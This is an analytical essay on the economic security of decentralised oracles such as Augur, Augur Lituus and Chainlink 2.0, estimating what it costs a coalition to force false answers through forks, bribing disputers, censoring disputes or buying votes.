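Suppose an attacker borrows just over 5 million tokens for 60 days at 10 per cent a year, reports False with them and returns them. The attacker pays about $820,000 in interest and gains $6 million. The lenders get back tokens that have lost $50 million in value.

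The attack works only if the lenders have to accept those tokens. If the loan must be repaid in tokens that still earn fees, the attacker must buy 5 million of them at $10 each and so bears the loss. An attacker who defaults loses the collateral, which lenders often require to be worth more than the loan. But an automatic lending contract cannot independently determine which tokens were used to report the truth, because contracts rely on oracles for that kind of information. It might accept any token with the right name, or the tokens of whichever branch won.

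Lenders can protect themselves by charging more or by recalling their tokens before the vote, since a 60-day fork gives them time. A lender who sees a 10 per cent chance of getting back worthless tokens would want about $1 per token for that risk alone. That is $5 million for the whole loan, which would take most of the attacker's profit.

An exchange that holds its customers' tokens is in a similar position. It could use those tokens to report False and leave the customers to bear the loss, although it would risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

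Short selling, or betting that a token's price will fall, passes part of the attacker's loss to whoever takes the other side of the bet. Suppose the attacker owns 5 million tokens, which become worthless after the lie, and the price of truthful tokens falls from $10 to $6 because customers leave. Shorting 5 million truthful tokens earns $20 million. With the $6 million from the false answer, that covers just over half of the $50 million loss. To break even, the attacker would have to short 11 million tokens, which is more than exist. Cash-settled futures are not limited by the number of tokens, but the attacker would need to find traders able to lose $44 million.

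A short position hedges the attack much better if its contract follows the price of the false branch, for instance because an exchange gives that branch the original token's name. The price then falls by the full $10, and shorting 4.4 million tokens is enough to break even.

Let H be everything the coalition recovers from lenders and traders in these ways. The condition then becomes

I + H < ½(p − p′)T

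Nobody can observe all private loans and derivatives, so H is as hard to measure as parasitic open interest. An analyst can at least check how many tokens are available to borrow and how large a short position the main exchanges allow.

### Augur Lituus

Augur's developers have tried to raise the cost of winning a fork. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reports on a whitepaper, published on 27 January 2026, that describes Augur Lituus, an oracle the Lituus Foundation is developing for other platforms to use. According to the whitepaper, an attack would cost roughly 134 per cent of the oracle's fully diluted valuation (the token's price multiplied by all the tokens due to exist), compared with about 92 per cent under the previous Augur design.

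The increase comes from the protocol creating and auctioning new tokens after a fork, so an attacker has to buy control twice. Suppose an attacker brings 4 million tokens to a false branch, and the protocol then restores its supply to 10 million. The attacker's share drops from 100 to 40 per cent, so they need to buy more than a million of the new tokens to regain a majority. This second purchase is expensive only if other people bid against them, and people who expect the false branch to become worthless have little reason to bid.

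Both percentages are well above the 50 per cent that the economic soundness condition gives when everybody votes and dropped tokens are worthless. Buying half of the supply would drive up the token's price, which could explain part of the difference. The percentages may not apply to attackers who bribe holders or borrow their tokens, because they don't have to buy tokens on the market.

They also don't show how large the valuation is. Augur's token, REP, traded at about 78 cents after the announcement, and CoinMarketCap's *Augur price* lists a supply of 11 million. The valuation was therefore about $8.6 million, and 134 per cent of it is $11.5 million. To make an attack on Polymarket's open interest of about $500 million unprofitable, Lituus's tokens would have to be worth at least $373 million, more than forty times REP's valuation, even without any parasitic bets. Fees from a customer of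 that size would raise the price by an amount that depends on the fee test.

The whitepaper also states that the design "establishes truth-telling as a strictly dominant strategy equilibrium". A strictly dominant strategy is better than every alternative whatever the other players do. But if all other holders move to the false branch and traders follow them, a truthful holder's tokens become worthless while a liar's keep earning fees. Truth-telling therefore isn't dominant, however expensive it is to bring that situation about. Williams and Peterson found no strictly dominant strategies in their own game, and called it an open question whether any contract that can't check the facts could create them. The whitepaper's claim is more plausible if it assumes that traders will abandon a false branch, but even then a holder with a large bet might prefer to lie when their vote decides the result.

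### The Moon Fork

In 2026, Augur's developers ran a live test of the existing fork procedure, which they called the Moon Fork. Micah Zoltu, a co-author of the *Augur* whitepaper, had launched a pool in October 2025 to collect enough REP to force a fork. The Defiant reported at the time that contributors would lose the tokens they deposited, and that the Lituus Foundation supported the test without taking part. Augur's old website no longer loaded properly, so Zoltu and others were building basic tools for reporting and moving tokens.

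The disputed market was about NASA's Artemis II moon mission. Augur's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week series of disputes in which holders staked tokens against an attacker, until one side ran out of money or the stakes grew large enough to start a fork. Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed* lists the fork as expected on 4 June, after a final bond of 275,000 REP, or 2.5 per cent of the supply. At 78 cents each, those tokens were worth about $215,000.

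The supply of the new tokens is the best evidence of the result. By 13 August, after the two-month window for choosing a branch should have closed, CoinGecko listed a supply of 6.546 million for the token REPV2_YES_1, or 59.5 per cent of the original 11 million. Some of these may be new tokens that Augur created to reward successful disputers, but the rewards are 40 per cent of the winning stakes and a fork starts once a single bond reaches 275,000, so they can't total more than a few hundred thousand. More than half of the original supply therefore appears to have moved to the Yes branch, so no other branch could have beaten it.

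If Yes was the true answer, the result supports the 2020 edition's assumption that at least half of the tokens would move to the true branch. But about 40 per cent of the supply didn't move, despite months of publicity and the threat of losing everything. At CoinGecko's price of about 76 cents, those tokens would have been worth more than $3 million. The share that moved was far below the prediction that nearly everybody would move, although much higher than the 20 per cent assumed in 2018.

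Turnout in a test also overstates S in a real attack, because a real attacker would try to win over some of the people who voted honestly in the test. Suppose 40 per cent of tokens never move and the attacker buys or bribes half of the rest. The true branch then gets just under 30 per cent, so the attacker needs only 30 per cent of the supply, not 50. At that level, the required multiple of native open interest is 5, so Augur's target would leave no room for sudden rises in open interest.

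The test also had little money at stake, so it couldn't show how holders would respond to large bribes. Applying the theorem to Augur is harder still because so few of its tokens trade. CoinGecko recorded $241.69 in sales of the new token in a day and put its total value at $4.99 million. In early December, CoinMarketCap still listed an Augur token with the original supply of 11 million. Its price had ranged from about 19 to 87 cents in a day, with no recorded trading volume. Multiplying those prices by the supply gives a total value between $2 million and $9.6 million, which at a multiple of 5 would protect between $400,000 and $1.9 million of native bets.

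## The cost of keeping every possible disputer silent

Lying in a fork would cost holders of the hypothetical oracle's tokens about $50 million, but this cost protects bettors only if somebody forces a fork. When an oracle accepts undisputed proposals, a coalition can instead pay every potential disputer to stay silent.

### Proposals, disputes and growing bonds

Williams and Peterson's second oracle adds one dispute round to the simple one. Whoever asks the question also proposes an answer and stakes d tokens on it. For a fixed period, any single holder can dispute the proposal by staking 2d tokens on a different answer. If nobody does, the oracle returns the proposed answer and gives back the stake. A dispute leads straight to a fork, in which the staked tokens must stay on the answers their owners chose. Those who staked on the winning answer take all the staked tokens, so a successful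 disputer earns d on a stake of 2d, a return of 50 per cent.

This design makes it cheap to force a fork. Anyone can start one by proposing a false answer, which costs d tokens, or $5,000 in the example. It costs nothing if the same person also files the first dispute, because this oracle doesn't destroy any of the stakes. A rival oracle might do this repeatedly to drive users away. Raising d wouldn't stop someone who takes both sides, and it would make honest queriers put up a larger stake for every question.

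The third oracle keeps the opening stake small and makes forks expensive through the doubling bonds described earlier. The bond for the kth dispute is 2ᵏd. One passage of the paper gives half these amounts, but its proofs use the ones here. In the example, someone who takes both sides through all nine disputes and finishes on the true answer stakes 511,500 tokens, 341,000 of them on that answer. With a 40 per cent return they get back 477,400, and the oracle destroys the other 34,100, so forcing a fork this way costs $341,000.

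This protection takes time. If each round lasted a week, a fork could come nine weeks after the proposal. Williams and Peterson considered a shortcut that pairs a tiny opening stake with a dispute bond 10,000 times as large. They rejected it because the disputer would earn only 0.01 per cent on the bond, and they doubted anyone would lock up money for that.

### Why a false proposal should meet a dispute

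Williams and Peterson's Theorem 5 covers the oracle with one dispute round. If holders expect honest reporting in a fork, the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player's choice is best at every point the game could reach. In it, the querier proposes the truth and nobody disputes, but somebody would dispute a false proposal. In the example, disputing a false answer earns $5,000 and disputing a true one loses $10,000, so a querier who lies should expect to lose the opening stake.

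Theorem 6 extends the result to a series of disputes under two further conditions. The return a must lie between zero and one half, and it must be common knowledge that at least one holder hasn't staked on a false answer. The proof works backwards from the last round before a fork:

1. Suppose the answer standing in the last round is true. Anyone who disputes it loses the whole bond in the fork, so nobody does.
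2. Suppose it is false. A holder with nothing staked on it earns 40 per cent of the bond by disputing, and silence never pays as much.
3. Everybody knows that such a holder exists, so everybody expects a dispute. Holders who staked on the false answer expect to lose those tokens anyway, and they too would rather earn the return.
4. One round earlier, anyone who disputes a true answer expects somebody to overturn the dispute. The most they can do is overturn it themselves with a bond twice as large. With a first bond of 1,000 tokens, they lose 1,000 and earn 0.4 × 2,000 = 800. The trick loses money whenever a is below one half.
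5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the original proposal.

The condition about one uncommitted holder matters because a holder with a large stake on the false answer can profit by staying silent. Suppose one holder has made all the false stakes in the example, which total 170,500 tokens by the ninth round. If nobody else will dispute the false answer, this holder earns 68,200 tokens by letting it stand. Disputing it would win 102,400 tokens but forfeit the 170,500, a net loss of 68,100.

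Both theorems assume that the fork would be honest and that holders can't sign contracts with one another. If a coalition can pay holders to stay silent, step 3 loses the certainty it depends on.

### The bribe bill

A holder who refuses the bribe when everyone else has accepted it collects the disputer's whole reward, worth a × b × p. Each of the n independent disputers is in that position, so the coalition must pay at least

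a × b × p × n

Williams and Peterson write this cost as a2dn and compare it directly with the gross gain I. Their bond is in tokens and the gain is in money, so the comparison requires a token price. The right price is the one that would follow a true answer, since it determines what the disputer's reward would be worth.

In the example, silencing 300 disputers at $4,000 each costs the coalition $1.2 million, which leaves it $4.8 million of its $6 million gain, although the same oracle passed the fork test by a factor of eight. The coalition's members also keep the value of their tokens, because queriers in this design drop tokens only after a fork.

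The paper argues that silence is cheapest to buy in the first round, because the bribe doubles with each later bond. That is true if n stays the same, but fewer people can post a larger bond. Suppose somebody disputes the false proposal with 1,000 tokens and the coalition replies with 2,000, so the next dispute takes 4,000. If only 40 holders have that many, their silence costs 40 × $16,000 = $640,000, about half the first-round bill. (If the first disputer is one of the 40, the coalition must add $14,000 to cover the bond that disputer already has at risk and the return on it.) Small holders could also pool their tokens to post the bond, and the coalition would have to pay each pool too.

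### Every silent holder is pivotal

Promising large sums only to pivotal voters can make a majority cheap to buy, but it saves nothing here. Any of the 300 holders could stop the attack by disputing, so if it succeeds, all of them were pivotal and the briber owes each one the promised sum. An offer like P + ε, which pays only if the attack fails, doesn't work either. A holder who expects everyone else to stay silent would get nothing from the offer by staying silent too, but $4,000 by disputing.

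Offering each holder less than $4,000 gives the coalition only a chance of silence. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) solves a game with the same payoffs, in which people who act share a fixed reward and people who hold back each collect a bribe. Suppose the coalition offers each of the 300 holders $3,000 for not disputing, whatever the others do, and everyone who tries to dispute is equally likely to get in first. In the equilibrium where all holders behave alike, each disputes with a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the chance that nobody does is about 55 per cent. The paper's equations also show that the chance of silence can't exceed the bribe divided by the reward, which is 75 per cent here. A coalition that can't profit from paying every holder $4,000 therefore can't profit on average from offering them less.

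Because any one holder could stop a false answer by disputing it, the bribes must also cover two losses that Williams and Peterson leave out. One is a fall in the token's price. If a false answer would lower the price by $1, a holder with 10,000 tokens would lose $10,000 by letting the answer through, and would want $14,000 to stay silent.

The coalition must also pay off bettors on the true side who could dispute the false answer. A trader with 1 million Yes shares loses $1 million if the oracle falsely returns No. If this trader has 1,000 tokens or can buy them in time, keeping them silent costs the coalition $1,004,000. If every bettor on the true side could object, the coalition would have to give back at least as much as it took from them. The $1.2 million figure therefore assumes that these bettors aren't watching or can't get tokens before the window closes, and that the false answer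 doesn't change the token's price.

### An open offer to anonymous holders

The cost calculation also assumes that the coalition knows whom to pay. Token balances are public on a blockchain, but their owners' names usually aren't. Williams and Peterson don't analyse an offer to unidentified holders, so what follows is an inference from their model.

Suppose the coalition promises $4,000 to every wallet that holds 1,000 tokens and stays silent. Someone with 50,000 tokens can spread them over fifty wallets and collect $200,000, though one payment would have been enough to keep that person quiet. The coalition is in effect paying $4 per token, or a × p. If its members own 1 million of the 10 million tokens, the bill rises towards

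a × p × 9 million = $36 million

The coalition could try to prevent splitting by basing payments on wallet balances from before it announced the offer. But newcomers could then buy 1,000 tokens each and dispute for the $4,000 reward. To keep them out, the coalition would have to get existing holders to lock up their tokens until the window closed. The 9 million tokens outside the coalition are enough for 9,000 bonds, so at $4,000 each this would cost $36 million again. The cost would be lower if some owners have lost access to their tokens or never look at them.

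A coalition that knows something about the holders pays an amount in between. Suppose it can identify 250 people who own 8 million tokens, while strangers own the other million. It pays the 250 people $1 million in total and the strangers $4 million, if it can stop the 250 from also claiming the open offer. The attack costs $5 million and still makes a profit. Anonymity can raise the bill by a factor of thirty, but an analyst can't rely on it to declare an oracle safe, because the attacker may know more about the holders than the analyst does.

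### Concentrating the reward on one objector

Chainlink is a network of nodes that report data such as prices to smart contracts. *Chainlink 2.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021) sketches a way to make the bribe needed to corrupt the network grow faster than the number of nodes. Each of n nodes deposits D dollars and reports an answer, and the network returns the majority answer. The system then gives the nodes a random order in which they may raise an alarm, which sends the question to a second, more expensive group of adjudicators. If the adjudicators find the majority wrong, the first node to raise the alarm takes the deposits of every node that reported falsely.

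A false answer needs at least (n + 1)/2 lying nodes, so the alarm is worth at least D(n + 1)/2. Each node gets its turn if those before it stay silent, so the briber must offer each of them that full amount. The total is

n × D(n + 1)/2 = D(n² + n)/2

With 100 nodes and $20,000 deposits, the deposits total $2 million and a briber needs about $100 million. With 300 nodes, the deposits total $6 million and the briber needs about $900 million. If all the nodes that raised an alarm shared the reward, each could expect only about $20,000, and the briber could bribe every node for little more than the total deposits.

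The idea is hard to apply to an oracle that begins with a single proposal. The large reward comes from confiscating a majority's deposits, but only the proposer has staked anything on a false proposal. A disputer can therefore receive at most the proposer's $5,000 stake, however many holders the oracle has.

The formula also rests on strong assumptions. Breidenbach and colleagues assume that the adjudicators are always right and can't be corrupted, much as Williams and Peterson assume an honest fork. Breidenbach and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls less than half of the nodes and can't substantially delay messages, and that the remaining nodes act only on financial incentives. They were still working on a formal proof. The nodes must also be independent. If ten companies ran ten nodes each, the briber would need only ten agreements at about $1 million each, which together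 come to a tenth of the advertised cost.

Chainlink launched a much simpler system. Its first staking release let participants raise an alert if a service missed predefined performance standards, which Chainlink presented as groundwork for later penalties. The second release, in November 2023, added them. Chainlink set a fixed reward of 7,000 of its LINK tokens for a valid alert and a fixed penalty of 700 LINK for each node operator, who could stake up to 75,000. The reward therefore doesn't grow with the deposits, and an operator with the maximum stake risks less than 1 per cent of it. According to Everstake's *Chainlink 2026*, an alert at launch was valid only if the feed for ether's dollar price had been down for more than three hours, so an alert about a false price reported on time would not have been valid.

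### Whether anybody is watching

A disputer has to notice the false proposal, and checking proposals takes effort. Suppose each check takes $2 worth of time and the reward is $4,000. A lone watcher then profits on average only if more than one proposal in 2,000 is false. If ten people watch and are equally likely to dispute first, the threshold rises to one in 200. Software that checked each proposal for a cent would lower the lone watcher's threshold to one in 400,000, but only for questions it can settle reliably.

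If Theorem 6 describes behaviour well, almost every proposal is true, so watchers earn nothing and some of them stop watching. Proposers then have less reason to be honest. With $5,000 at risk and $6 million to gain, a false proposal is worth trying if more than about one in 1,200 would get through.

Silence also costs less to buy when holders are inattentive. If only 30 of the 300 eligible holders check proposals, and the coalition knows which 30, the cost falls from $1.2 million to $120,000. Bettors are likely to watch more closely than token holders with no bet, since they are protecting their own money. But small bettors may leave the checking to others, and a large bettor who notices with only minutes left may not be able to get 1,000 tokens in time.

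### Keeping a dispute off the blockchain

An attacker might also stop the dispute from being recorded. Williams and Peterson assume that the blockchain resists censorship and call this assumption critical, because an attacker who can block disputes doesn't need to bribe any token holders.

On Ethereum, a validator proposes a block about every 12 seconds, and whoever assembles the block decides which transactions go into it. Users pay a base fee, which Ethereum destroys, and a tip, which goes to the proposer. A proposer who leaves a transaction out loses only the tip. Saraf, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Censorship*, calculate that at early-2026 fee levels a briber could therefore keep a transaction out of a block for about 9 per cent of what its sender would pay. If a disputer's transaction offers $1 in total and the dispute window lasts two hours, or 600 blocks, blocking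 it throughout would cost about $54.

That price applies to a disputer who never raises their tip. A disputer who notices the delay can bid more, and needs to get the dispute into only one block, while the attacker has to outbid them in every block. Berger and colleagues prove that the attacker then needs a budget equal to the disputer's multiplied by the number of blocks. A disputer who stands to earn $4,000 could offer nearly all of it as a tip, so blocking the dispute for 600 blocks would take up to $2.4 million.

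Blocking the dispute thus costs up to $4,000 per block, while bribing disputers to stay silent costs $4,000 each. With 300 disputers, blocking is cheaper if the dispute window is shorter than 300 blocks, or one hour. Blocking costs even less if the disputer is short of cash, because the tip is due long before the reward arrives. It costs far more if a bettor has $1 million at stake.

Some proposers are also harder to bribe. Berger and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent run default software that ranks transactions by tip. To keep a dispute out of such a block, the attacker has to fill it with other transactions. This costs about 60 times the disputer's tip for the large transactions they studied. Twelve such blocks in a two-hour window would raise the cost from $2.4 million to $5.2 million.

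Censorship already happens on Ethereum for legal reasons. Saraf and colleagues cite monitoring from early 2026 in which roughly 35 per cent of the firms that assemble blocks, and half of the relays that pass blocks on to proposers, censored some transactions. They note that this mainly causes delay, since a censored transaction can wait for a validator in another jurisdiction. The delay would matter to a disputer only if the dispute window were very short.

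In *EIP-7805*, Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues (2024) proposed a stronger guarantee for Ethereum, called FOCIL, which would let a committee of validators force transactions into every block. Its champions wrote in *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* that it guarantees any valid transaction will be included within a bounded time. The *focil-devnet-0 spec*, for a test network planned for 31 August 2026, uses a committee of 16. According to Berger and colleagues' analysis, a committee multiplies the cost of censorship by nearly its size, which would raise the $2.4 million to close to $38 million.

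*Multiple Proposer Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2025) points out that the guarantee does not cover congested blocks, because their producers may leave out listed transactions without penalty. Berger and colleagues expect this to be rare, since Ethereum's base fee climbs steeply when blocks stay full.

For now, oracles can't rely on FOCIL. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-written report based on an article in Unchained, describes a call on 3 December at which developers agreed to remove it from Hegotá, an upgrade planned for 2027. They cited its complexity and wanted to concentrate on defences against quantum computers. Formal ratification was due the following week. An oracle's designers can still lengthen the dispute window themselves. In the example, each extra hour raises the cost of censoring a dispute by as much as $1.2 million, but it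 also delays every undisputed answer by an hour.

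## How widely tokens must be spread

Silencing n independent disputers costs a coalition a × b × p × n, which is more than the gross gain when

n > I/(a × b × p)

In the example, keeping each disputer silent costs $4,000, and $6 million ÷ $4,000 = 1,500, so the oracle needs more than 1,500 independent disputers with at least 1,000 tokens each. The last section's example has only 300, a fifth of that.

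The number of disputers needed changes with the market, while token holdings may change slowly. If the token's price fell to $5, the oracle would need more than 3,000 disputers. If a surge in betting raised the gain to $9.2 million, it would need more than 2,300.

Other systems that rely on objectors have a similar requirement. *Calyx* (2025) describes a rollup in which anyone who proves that the operator posted an invalid batch of transactions wins the operator's stake. According to its security analysis, an attack is profitable if the money locked in the rollup exceeds the total bribes to all known verifiers. With $50 million locked, a $100,000 stake and cheap proofs, the rollup would need more than 500 verifiers to make an attack unprofitable.

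### The ceiling

A token can back only one bond at a time, so n can't exceed T/b, which is 10,000 here. Putting that number into the bribe bill gives

a × b × p × (T/b) = a × p × T

The bond cancels out, leaving $40 million. The disputers' rewards can't protect against a gain above 40 per cent of the tokens' market value, however widely the tokens are spread. Protecting against a gain of that size would require 10,000 separate people with exactly 1,000 tokens each, all watching and none in the coalition.

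A fork that makes liars' tokens worthless costs them 50 per cent of market value. The ceiling on the cost of buying silence is always lower, because Theorem 6 requires a to be less than one half. Holders or bettors who would lose money from a false answer want more than the reward to stay silent, which can raise the cost above the ceiling, but an analyst can't count on such people having tokens and paying attention.

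Raising the bond doesn't necessarily help an oracle that falls short of the requirement, which is equivalent to n × b > I/(a × p). The right-hand side is 1.5 million tokens here, so with a bond of 5,000 tokens the oracle needs only a little over 300 disputers, but each must have 5,000 tokens.

Limiting the gain is often easier. An oracle with only 300 disputers can safely settle questions with up to $1.2 million at stake. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, takes this approach. It calculates the cost of buying a majority of the stake and the cost of bribery, and recommends that applications bring only disputes worth less than the lower of the two.

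### The requirement in later rounds

Williams and Peterson conclude that the first dispute round sets the strictest requirement. The bond in round k is 2ᵏd tokens, so the oracle needs more than I/(a × 2ᵏd × p) disputers. This threshold is 1,500 in round one, 750 in round two and 375 in round three.

But fewer people can post a larger bond, so n can fall faster than the requirement does. Suppose 2,000 people have 1,500 tokens each and everyone else has fewer than 1,000. Silencing all 2,000 in round one would cost $8 million, so a false proposal doesn't pay. Instead, the coalition can wait for an honest querier to propose the true answer, then dispute it by staking 1,000 tokens on the false one. Overturning this dispute takes 2,000 tokens, which nobody has. The false outcome stands, and the coalition collects $6 million without paying any bribes. It also earns the $4,000 reward for a successful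 dispute.

A holder could buy another 500 tokens for $5,000 before the round ends. The coalition would then post 4,000 tokens, and the next objector would need 8,000, or $80,000 worth.

*Augur* lets many holders fill one bond together, which fixes this weakness. Anyone can add tokens to an outcome during the seven-day round. If the total reaches the bond, the dispute succeeds; otherwise, the contributors get their tokens back. The table shows how pooling affects the 2,000 holders.

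| Round | Bond in tokens | Disputers needed | Holders who can post it alone | Separate groups if the 2,000 pool their tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,501 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 751 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 376 | 0 | 666 |
| 6 | 32,000 | 47 | 0 | 90 |
| 9 | 256,000 | 6 | 0 | 11 |

Let nₖ be the largest number of separate people or groups that could each post the bond in round k, with nobody belonging to more than one group. The full requirement is then

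nₖ > I/(a × 2ᵏd × p) for every round k before a fork

Every round matters because a false outcome can be standing at the start of any of them. Honest holders have to respond in the odd rounds if the original proposal is false, and in the even rounds if it is true and the coalition disputes it.

Without pooling, this is hard to satisfy. Six people with 256,000 tokens each would be enough for round nine. Round eight needs twelve people with 128,000 tokens, so there must be six more of them, and each earlier round similarly needs about twice as many people as the one after it. Even the most economical arrangement takes about 7.5 million of the 10 million tokens. With m rounds, the largest gain that any distribution can protect against without pooling is

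2 × a × p × T/(m + 1)

For nine rounds that is $8 million instead of $40 million.

Pooling restores the higher ceiling only if the pools can form. Suppose 14,000 people have 500 tokens each, and the coalition offers each of them $10 not to contribute to a 2,000-token bond. A holder who expects nobody else to contribute does better by taking the $10, so the coalition could stop them all from contributing for as little as $140,000. Four holders who trusted each other to contribute would refuse the bribe, because they would share a reward of $8,000. An analyst should therefore count a pool only if its members can find one another and act before the round ends. Seven days may be enough, but two hours probably isn't. The pool that Zoltu organised for Augur's Moon Fork opened months before the disputes.

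### Who counts as independent

A list of wallets with at least 1,000 tokens usually overstates n. To get from wallets to disputers, an analyst has to merge some of them and leave others out:

- **Wallets with the same owner** count once, since one payment silences them all.
- **An exchange** counts once, however many customers' tokens it holds. The customers can't dispute unless they withdraw their tokens in time.
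- **Coalition members** don't count. These may include the proposer and anyone with a large bet on the false outcome.
- **Inattentive holders** don't count, because nobody has to pay them for silence.

The effect can be large. Here is a count for a hypothetical oracle with the usual $4,000 reward:

| Step | Disputers left | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| List all wallets with at least 1,000 tokens | 2,400 | $9.6 million |
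| Merge 700 wallets that belong to 200 people | 1,900 | $7.6 million |
| Merge 50 wallets that belong to two exchanges | 1,852 | $7.4 million |
| Remove 52 coalition members | 1,800 | $7.2 million |
| Remove 1,200 people who don't check proposals in time | 600 | $2.4 million |

The oracle seems safe against a gain of $6 million until the last step accounts for attention, which is also the hardest item to estimate. The best available evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose token holders vote on how to run them and spend their money. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, report average voter participation of 0.7 per cent in Aave, a lending service, and about 20 per cent in Optimism, which runs a rollup. Disputing differs from voting, since it pays a reward but requires people to notice a false proposal quickly.

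Delegates, who vote with other people's tokens, also count once each, so delegation can raise n as well as lower it. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, note that people who don't vote act like a single large holder, which they call the "inactivity whale". If 5,000 such people delegate their tokens to ten active delegates, an oracle gains ten potential disputers, provided that the delegates can stake the tokens as well as vote with them.

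### When spreading tokens makes lying cheaper

When a false answer needs a majority of votes instead of silence, spreading the tokens can make it cheaper.

Suppose an oracle ends in a simple majority vote, and a false answer would cut the price of every token from $10 to $2, however its owner voted. Someone who owned 51 per cent of the 10 million tokens would decide the result alone and lose 5.1 million × $8 = $40.8 million by lying, so they wouldn't lie for a smaller bribe.

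If the tokens are divided equally among 1,001 people, each has about 9,990 tokens and would lose about $79,900 if False won. But each sees only a 2 per cent chance that their vote will decide the result. Voting False therefore adds only about $1,600 to their expected loss, and 501 of them would do so for bribes totalling about $0.8 million.

The bribe works only if the holders don't know that exactly 501 people have accepted, so the briber approaches more than 501. Even if all 1,001 accepted $1,600, the briber would pay only about $1.6 million, and a contract that pays only pivotal voters could cost far less.

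A large holder protects the oracle only if they bear the loss when the token's price falls. An exchange voting with its customers' tokens does not bear that loss, and neither does an investor who has shorted the token.

Newman estimates that a small miner's chance of deciding whether an attack succeeds is roughly proportional to the miner's share of the computing power. A miner half as large then wants only a quarter of the bribe, because they have half as much to lose and are half as likely to cause the loss. By this estimate, each of the 1,001 token holders would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being pivotal instead of 2 per cent, and the 501 votes would cost about $40,000.

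Newman's theorem concerns an attacker who wants to replace a blockchain's recent blocks. In each step, a randomly selected miner adds a block to either the honest version or the attacker's. The attacker compensates miners who help for the block reward they give up and pays them an extra amount that depends on how close the contest is. Newman proves that this scheme has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every miner who isn't committed to honesty helps at every step.

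The proof assumes that miners care only about their mining income and trust the attacker to pay. It also assumes that a successful attack would end all future income, which makes miners as expensive to bribe as possible. The attack is likely to succeed if the honest miners and the largest miner willing to take a bribe together hold less than half of the power.

In Newman's Bitcoin example, miners with 60 per cent of the mining power join the attack, and none of them has more than 5 per cent. Replacing about a day of transactions would have an expected cost of about $310 million at 2023 prices. Compensating all miners for the business they would lose would cost about 80 times as much. But the attacker might have to pay up to $60 billion if the contest stayed close, so only someone who can credibly promise that much can take advantage of the low expected cost.

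### What voting-bloc entropy shows

Austgen and colleagues also study how the spread of tokens affects bribery, using a measure they call voting-bloc entropy. It puts people who want the same results into one bloc, and people who don't care into another. If the largest bloc has a share s of the tokens, the version in their theorems equals

−log₂ s

The score is 1 if the largest bloc holds half of the tokens, 2 if it holds a quarter and 3 if it holds an eighth. Splitting one person's tokens among many wallets doesn't change the score, as long as the analyst knows that the wallets belong to the same person.

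Theorem 3.8 shows that when the score is higher, a briber who already owns tokens has to buy more to guarantee the result. If the briber's bloc has 3 million of our 10 million tokens, it has to buy about 2 million more to reach half, but if it has 1 million, it has to buy about 4 million. The theorem assumes that the briber belongs to the largest bloc and that the whole bloc votes together without payment.

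Theorem 3.9 similarly claims that a higher score means an outside briber must corrupt more people. Its proof divides the number of tokens needed by the size of the largest bloc, which gives the right number of people only if the other blocs the briber needs are about as large. For example, ten holders with 10 per cent each have a higher score than one holder with 20 per cent and eighty with 1 per cent each. But a briber who needs more than half of the tokens has to win over six people in the first case and 32 in the second.

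Both theorems are stated in numbers of tokens or people, not money. Austgen and colleagues separately argue, as Newman does, that a fixed number of tokens costs less to buy from many small holders than from a few large ones, because large holders are more likely to be pivotal. In the oracle where a false answer costs holders $8 per token, a single holder who could supply the missing 2 million tokens would want $16 million. Buying 4 million from people who each see a 2 per cent chance of being pivotal would cost $640,000, a twenty-fifth as much.

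A briber also has to reach all these people, but software can make that cheap. Austgen and colleagues built a working program, called a Dark DAO, for buying votes secretly. A participant keeps tokens in a wallet whose key the program controls. The program casts the vote the briber paid for, and the participant can still use the wallet for other things. At October 2023 prices, the four transactions a new participant needed cost about a third of a cent in total. Secrecy also helps the briber because holders can't see how many others have accepted. Austgen and colleagues didn't consider this a threat to DAOs at the time, because a few large holders already controlled most votes.

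Fábrega and colleagues estimate the measure from voting records, grouping holders by how they voted on ten proposals at a time. The average score was 0.99 for Optimism and 0.54 for Aave, equivalent to a largest bloc holding about 50 and 69 per cent of the tokens respectively. They tested the method on Uniswap, a token exchange that holds a preliminary vote to build agreement before each binding one. As they expected, the score was lower in binding votes (0.66) than in preliminary votes (0.78).

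But the score can't replace n in an oracle. Two strangers who both vote for the truth belong to the same bloc, yet a coalition has to pay each of them to stay silent. If all the holders were honest and attentive, they would form one bloc with a score of zero, however expensive it was to silence them.

### Which effect governs

To tell whether spreading tokens helps, ask what a single holder changes by refusing a bribe.

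| Route to a false answer | What one holder's refusal does | Effect of spreading tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays silent | Stops the lie and earns the reward | Raises the cost until holdings become too small to fund a bond |
| A majority lies, and liars lose their own tokens' value | Saves the holder's own tokens | Little effect |
| A majority lies, and every token loses value alike | Rarely changes anything | Lowers the cost |

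The middle row describes a fork after which queriers drop the liars. Newman finds a similar result for Ethereum, where slashing makes each attacker bear the loss, so small validators are no longer much cheaper to bribe. This protection is weaker if a lie also drives away the oracle's customers, because truthful tokens then lose value too.

Spreading tokens widely can strengthen one stage of an oracle and weaken another. If 1,001 equal holders face an 80 per cent price fall, each wants about $83,900 to leave a false proposal undisputed, so a coalition would have to pay about $84 million to prevent a dispute. But if a dispute leads to a simple majority vote, the coalition can let someone object and then buy the vote for about $0.8 million. The same holders would protect the oracle much better if disputes led to a fork that penalised individual liars.

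### Why the Gini index and the number of holders don't help

The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, where one person has nearly everything. Neither the index nor the number of holders shows whether enough people can post a bond.

| Holders | Number of holders | Gini index | Able to post 1,000 tokens alone | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
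| 100 people with 100,000 tokens each | 100 | 0 | 100 | $0.4 million |
| 100,000 people with 100 tokens each | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | nothing, unless they pool |
| 1,600 people with 6,000 tokens each, and 400,000 with one token each | 401,600 | 0.96 | 1,600 | $6.4 million |

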